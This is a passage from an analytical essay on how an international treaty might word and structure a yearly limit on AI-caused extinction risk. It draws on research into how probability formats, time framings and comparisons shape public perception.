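*e*^(−*μt*)

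If the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes were 1 in 87,000, humans would have had only a 10% chance of lasting this long, so the true rate is probably lower. At 1 in 14,000 a year, their chance of survival would have been about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly below that. These limits cover every natural cause, including unknown ones.

American regulators aim to keep the danger from a nuclear plant to 0.1% of its neighbours' other risks. If a treaty allowed AI to add 0.1% of 1 in 87,000, its limit would be 1 in 87 million a year, which is 87 times stricter than the ministers' clause. The drafters could express that limit in any of these ways:

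| Wording | Reading it invites |
|---|---|
| A 0.00000115% chance a year | Practically zero |
| A 1 in 87 million chance a year | A lottery that somebody could lose |
| A 1 in 870,000 chance over a century | A danger to our grandchildren |
| Once in 87 million years, on average | Nothing that will happen in our time |
| 94 expected deaths a year | A steady toll, as from a dangerous industry |
| One expected death every four days | The same toll in smaller portions |
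| For each person, a third of the risk of one airline flight a year | Ordinary safety |
| A thousandth of the upper bound on natural risk | A tiny addition to what nature does anyway |

The right-hand column is partly guesswork, because nobody has tested these sentences on voters.

### How people read small probabilities

Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, asked people in Britain to imagine receiving an estimate of their own risk of dying if they caught the disease. Participants rated five risks, from 0.1% to 20%, on a slider from 0 ("very low risk") to 100 ("very high risk"). Some saw percentages, while others saw the same risks as numbers out of 100, numbers out of 1,000, or "1 in x". For risks above 0.1%, people rated "1 in x" about 30 points higher than the same percentage. Numbers out of 1,000 added about 13 points and numbers out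 of 100 about 10.

In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reviewed 161 articles on how the public reads health risks and found strong evidence that "1 in x" makes a risk seem larger. Sixteen findings showed the effect and six did not. Pighin (2023) notes that researchers have usually tested it by showing people one format at a time. Most voters would also see a treaty limit in only one format.

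The evidence on other frequencies is mixed. Ancker and colleagues found no difference between percentages and rates such as "10 in 100", but their search ended in 2020. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* reports experiments in which participants thought a flu vaccine was more likely to cause fever when the risk was given as a frequency rather than a percentage. The effect was moderate (partial eta squared of 0.083), and the effect of negative versus positive wording was slightly larger (0.097).

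Ministers who wanted the limit to sound small would therefore choose the percentage, or promise a 99.99999885% chance of avoiding extinction from AI each year. But the format mattered least at the smallest risk on the slider, which was still 87,000 times larger than this limit. The explanation for the effect may not carry over either. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* suggests that the "1" helps people picture a single person, whereas in a treaty on extinction it would stand for the death of everyone.

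A risk can also seem larger without worrying people more. In another experiment by Freeman and colleagues, one group rated "120 out of 1000" at 43 on the slider and another rated "12%" at 36, but the groups did not differ significantly in worry. The political cost to a government depends on whether people vote differently, and Ancker and colleagues found much better evidence that formats change perceptions than that they change behaviour.

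Stating a risk as a waiting time can make it seem much smaller. Weinstein, Kolb and Goldstein (1996), in *Using Time Intervals Between Expected Events to Communicate Risk Magnitudes*, asked 705 homeowners about a hypothetical case of arsenic in drinking water. The risk of cancer was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the water supplied either a town of 2,000 people or a city of 200,000. Some homeowners also learned the average time between expected deaths, which ranged from four months to 3,500 years. In the small town, this information reduced the perceived threat and need for action nearly as much as a hundredfold reduction in the risk itself. In the city it made no difference.

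If this result applied to extinction, writing "once in 87 million years" might calm people about as much as tightening the limit from one in a million to one in 87 million. The phrase is also a little misleading, because it suggests that extinction happens on a schedule and can happen more than once.

A risk can also sound worse when it is stated over a longer period. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, argued that drivers neglect seat belts because the risk on any single trip is too low to worry them, and that they need to see the risk differently. By the same reasoning, 1 in 870,000 over a century should sound worse than 1 in 87 million a year. In *How to make a risk seem riskier*, 48 participants rated risks stated as numbers of deaths, and those shown deaths per year rated the risks higher than those shown deaths per day. An opponent should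 therefore prefer "94 deaths a year" to "one every four days", although the sample was small.

Some voters will react the same way however the number is worded. According to *Dreadful possibilities, neglected probabilities*, people who are frightened of an outcome may pay almost as much to remove a small chance of it as to remove a chance 20 times larger. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes the opposite reaction in a laboratory experiment on insurance, where many participants offered nothing for cover, apparently because they thought the loss was too unlikely to worry about. People who treat 1 in 87 million as zero won't object to the limit in any wording, while people who picture everyone dying may object to it in every wording. Careful wording can help only with people whose reactions fall between these two, or by making one reaction more common than the other.

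### A duty to stop

The ministers' clause declares a risk tolerable. A treaty could instead use the same kind of limit in a prohibition: *No Party shall allow an AI system to operate unless assessors have established that AI, including that system, adds less than 1 in 87 million a year to the probability of human extinction.* Opponents could no longer quote the government as calling any chance of extinction tolerable. People who object to the attitude expressed by calling such a risk tolerable, as Anderson might, would also have less to object to. Nobody has compared the two wordings in an experiment.

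If the treaty has no other rule, a sceptic can rightly object that this wording grants the same permission, since any system below the limit may still go ahead. But drafters could add that meeting the limit gives a developer no right to operate and no defence in court, and that regulators may still refuse a licence or demand further precautions. The two clauses would then have different legal effects, and a minister accused of playing with words could explain the difference.

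The details of the order matter more than its tone. *A Party shall stop any AI system whose risk exceeds 1 in 87 million a year* sounds just as strict, but assessors would first have to show that a system exceeded the limit, and with estimates this uncertain they might never be able to. Under the other version, the same uncertainty would keep the system switched off. Governments that want to lead in AI would have good reason to push for the weaker sentence, and much of the public would probably not notice the change.

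### A comparison with natural risk

Comparing the risk from AI with natural risks means ministers don't have to put a monetary value on anything. It also gives them the simple defence that AI may add no more than a thousandth of the danger humanity has always faced.

That defence may be false. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated only an upper bound on the natural risk, and the actual risk could be far lower. Kent's figure for a large asteroid strike, one in 100 million a year, is slightly below the treaty's limit. Ministers who promised to keep the danger from AI to a thousandth of the natural danger might therefore have allowed AI to be as dangerous as asteroids. They could truthfully say "a thousandth of the highest natural risk that fits our long survival", but few voters would find that reassuring.

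Governments could also argue about which bound to use:

| Bound on natural extinction | Limit if AI adds 0.1% | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 a year (modern humans, near certainty) | 1 in 14 million a year | 590 |
| 1 in 87,000 a year (modern humans, modest confidence) | 1 in 87 million a year | 94 |
| 1 in 870,000 a year (the genus *Homo*, modest confidence) | 1 in 870 million a year | 9 |

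The bottom row relies on the two million years that humans and their close relatives have existed. A delegation that wanted a lax treaty could defend the top row as the most certain, and one that wanted a strict treaty could defend the bottom row as using the longest record.

According to Kent, several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. A limit of 1 in 87 million would be about 11 times too high to pass. Kent found that many thoughtful people liked some version of the test, but he disagreed with them. If an industry killed 10,000 people a year without their consent, he wrote, nobody would accept the excuse that far more people die naturally. He also pointed out that governments may be able to deflect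 asteroids, so humanity may not have to live with the natural risk.

A comparison can still help people grasp the size of a number, even if it can't justify the risk. In experiments about accidents at a chemical plant, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (*Making Low Probabilities Useful*, 2001) found that people needed fairly rich information about other risks before they could tell low probabilities apart. One phrase in a treaty can't provide that. People may also suspect the government's motives for choosing a particular comparison. Freeman and colleagues warned that comparisons between very different risks can seem manipulative, and found that people thought the odds of other dangers they faced were less helpful than information on how the same disease affected different kinds of people. A government would do better to put several comparisons in a public guide, including some that make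 the limit look lax.

### Lives against lives

Tetlock's experiments suggest that people object less to a trade-off once they see that there are lives on both sides. The stricter limit makes it easier to argue that AI would prevent more deaths than it would be expected to cause, because it would have to save more than 94 people a year instead of more than 8,200.

Supporters would still need evidence that the dangerous systems themselves save lives. If a modest program that reads scans finds tumours early, the patients it saves are not a reason to permit a superintelligence. The relevant figure is the number of extra people who would live because the treaty allowed the riskiest systems, and nobody can count them before those systems exist.

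The treaty could require developers to prove a medical benefit in independent trials, using safer systems, before regulators consider a riskier one for the same purpose. This would at least stop companies from citing untested cures. But a trial can't determine whether a patient's gain justifies a risk to everyone else, and success with the safer systems might show that the riskier one is unnecessary.

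It also matters who makes the argument. Gallagher's *Rachel Ruttan on Business' Role in Eroding Sacred Values* discusses seven studies in which Ruttan and a colleague showed people examples of organisations promoting sacred values, such as patriotism or racial justice, for their own benefit. *Instrumental use erodes sacred values* (Ruttan, 2021) explains that people's commitment to a value can weaken when they see others invoke it for money or reputation. If AI companies filled their advertisements with cancer patients, voters might see saving lives as just another sales pitch. They might even become less protective of human life, which would make the clause easier to pass, but for a bad reason.

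The order in which supporters present the case may also matter. Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence, from two findings, that people worry more about a drug's side effects when they hear about its benefits first. A treaty that described the promise of new medicines before the risk of extinction might therefore alarm readers more than one that described the risk first.

### A number in the annex

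Drafters could keep the number out of the main text: *The Parties shall keep the risk of human extinction from AI negligible, as determined by the Technical Committee.* The committee would then set the limit of 1 in 87 million in an annex, as in aviation and shipping, where the probabilities appear in manuals and regulations that few passengers read. Experts could also update the annex without sending a new treaty to forty parliaments.

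Giving the public only words could backfire, though. *Words or numbers?*, a review of experiments on information about medicines, combined ten comparisons and found that people who read about a side effect's likelihood in words rated it more likely than people who read a number, by 0.8 to 1.4 points. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who saw only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who saw words and numbers together, and the gap was larger for unlikely side effects. Some voters who read "negligible" might likewise imagine a one-in-a-thousand risk and be relieved to hear that the real figure is lower.

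But a medicine leaflet that gives a number only informs the patient of a risk, whereas a treaty that gives one also permits the risk. People may therefore resent an exact figure from a minister even if they would welcome it from a pharmacist. "Negligible" may also sound closer to zero than the words used in these experiments, such as "common" or "rare".

Delegation may only postpone the dispute. When a journalist finds the annex, or someone leaks it, the story will be that ministers hid the odds of extinction, which will damage them more than the odds alone. Governments can avoid this by having the committee publish its number before parliaments vote on the treaty. Governments would lose some of the obscurity that made an annex attractive, but they could still say that an expert body chose the number, and they could publish its reasons.

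Voters may not accept that experts should choose the number. Kent complained that the decision about the colliders had depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the laboratories consulted, which might not match the views of the public or even of risk specialists. The same complaint would apply to a committee chosen by AI companies. Adding members of the public would help, as would barring anyone with a financial interest in AI from voting. Governments would still fight over the seats, because whoever controlled the committee could decide whose systems passed.

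### A limit that may only be tightened

The treaty could also forbid governments to raise the limit. The disputes over the value of a statistical life suggest that people object more to losing protection than to the original figure, so this ban would prevent the change most likely to anger them. A minister could then promise that the limit would never be looser than it was when the treaty was signed.

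The rule suits a limit based on natural risk, because evidence of a longer human past can only lower that limit. Some fossils from Morocco are about 315,000 years old. If drafters counted from that date instead of 200,000 years ago, the bound on natural risk would fall to 1 in 137,000 a year and the treaty's limit to 1 in 137 million.

Only a species that has survived can look back at its own history, so a long record of survival may partly reflect luck. Correcting for this loosens the bound by less than a factor of two in the models that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider plausible. If later research supported a bigger correction, the rule would hold governments to a limit they no longer believed in, and some might leave the treaty.

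Governments might also refuse to sign, or insist on a lax limit at the start, if a future committee could tighten the limit until it banned their own systems. Letting governments block an amendment if enough of them object, as the shipping convention does, would reassure reluctant signatories, but a determined group of them could then block every improvement.

The rule would be of little use if assessors could switch to a method that gave lower estimates. The treaty could require them to publish results under both the old and new methods for several years, so that outsiders could tell whether a lower estimate came from safer AI or from the change in method.

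### When opponents change the wording back

Opponents will reword whatever number ministers publish. Kent did this with the bound of 2 in 100 million that one group of physicists had calculated for the Brookhaven collider. He acknowledged that it was comparable to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, which worries hardly anybody, but he multiplied it by the world's population to get 120 expected deaths. The same calculation turns the treaty's limit into 94 expected deaths a year, and a government that had published only the percentage would have to explain why it had done so.

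A new label, like those proposed for the value of a statistical life, is especially easy to attack because it changes only the wording. A published annex or a duty to prove safety is easier to defend because governments have to do the same things even if opponents describe it differently.

Ministers could also publish the harsher wordings. Freeman and colleagues recommended giving people a percentage together with the expected number of deaths among 10,000 people, because the second format makes the risk seem higher and so balances the first. For the treaty, a government could print the yearly odds, the odds over a century and the 94 expected deaths side by side. Ministers would lose most of what they might gain from reassuring wording, but nobody could accuse them of hiding the expected deaths. Newspapers would still pick one version for the headline, probably not the percentage.
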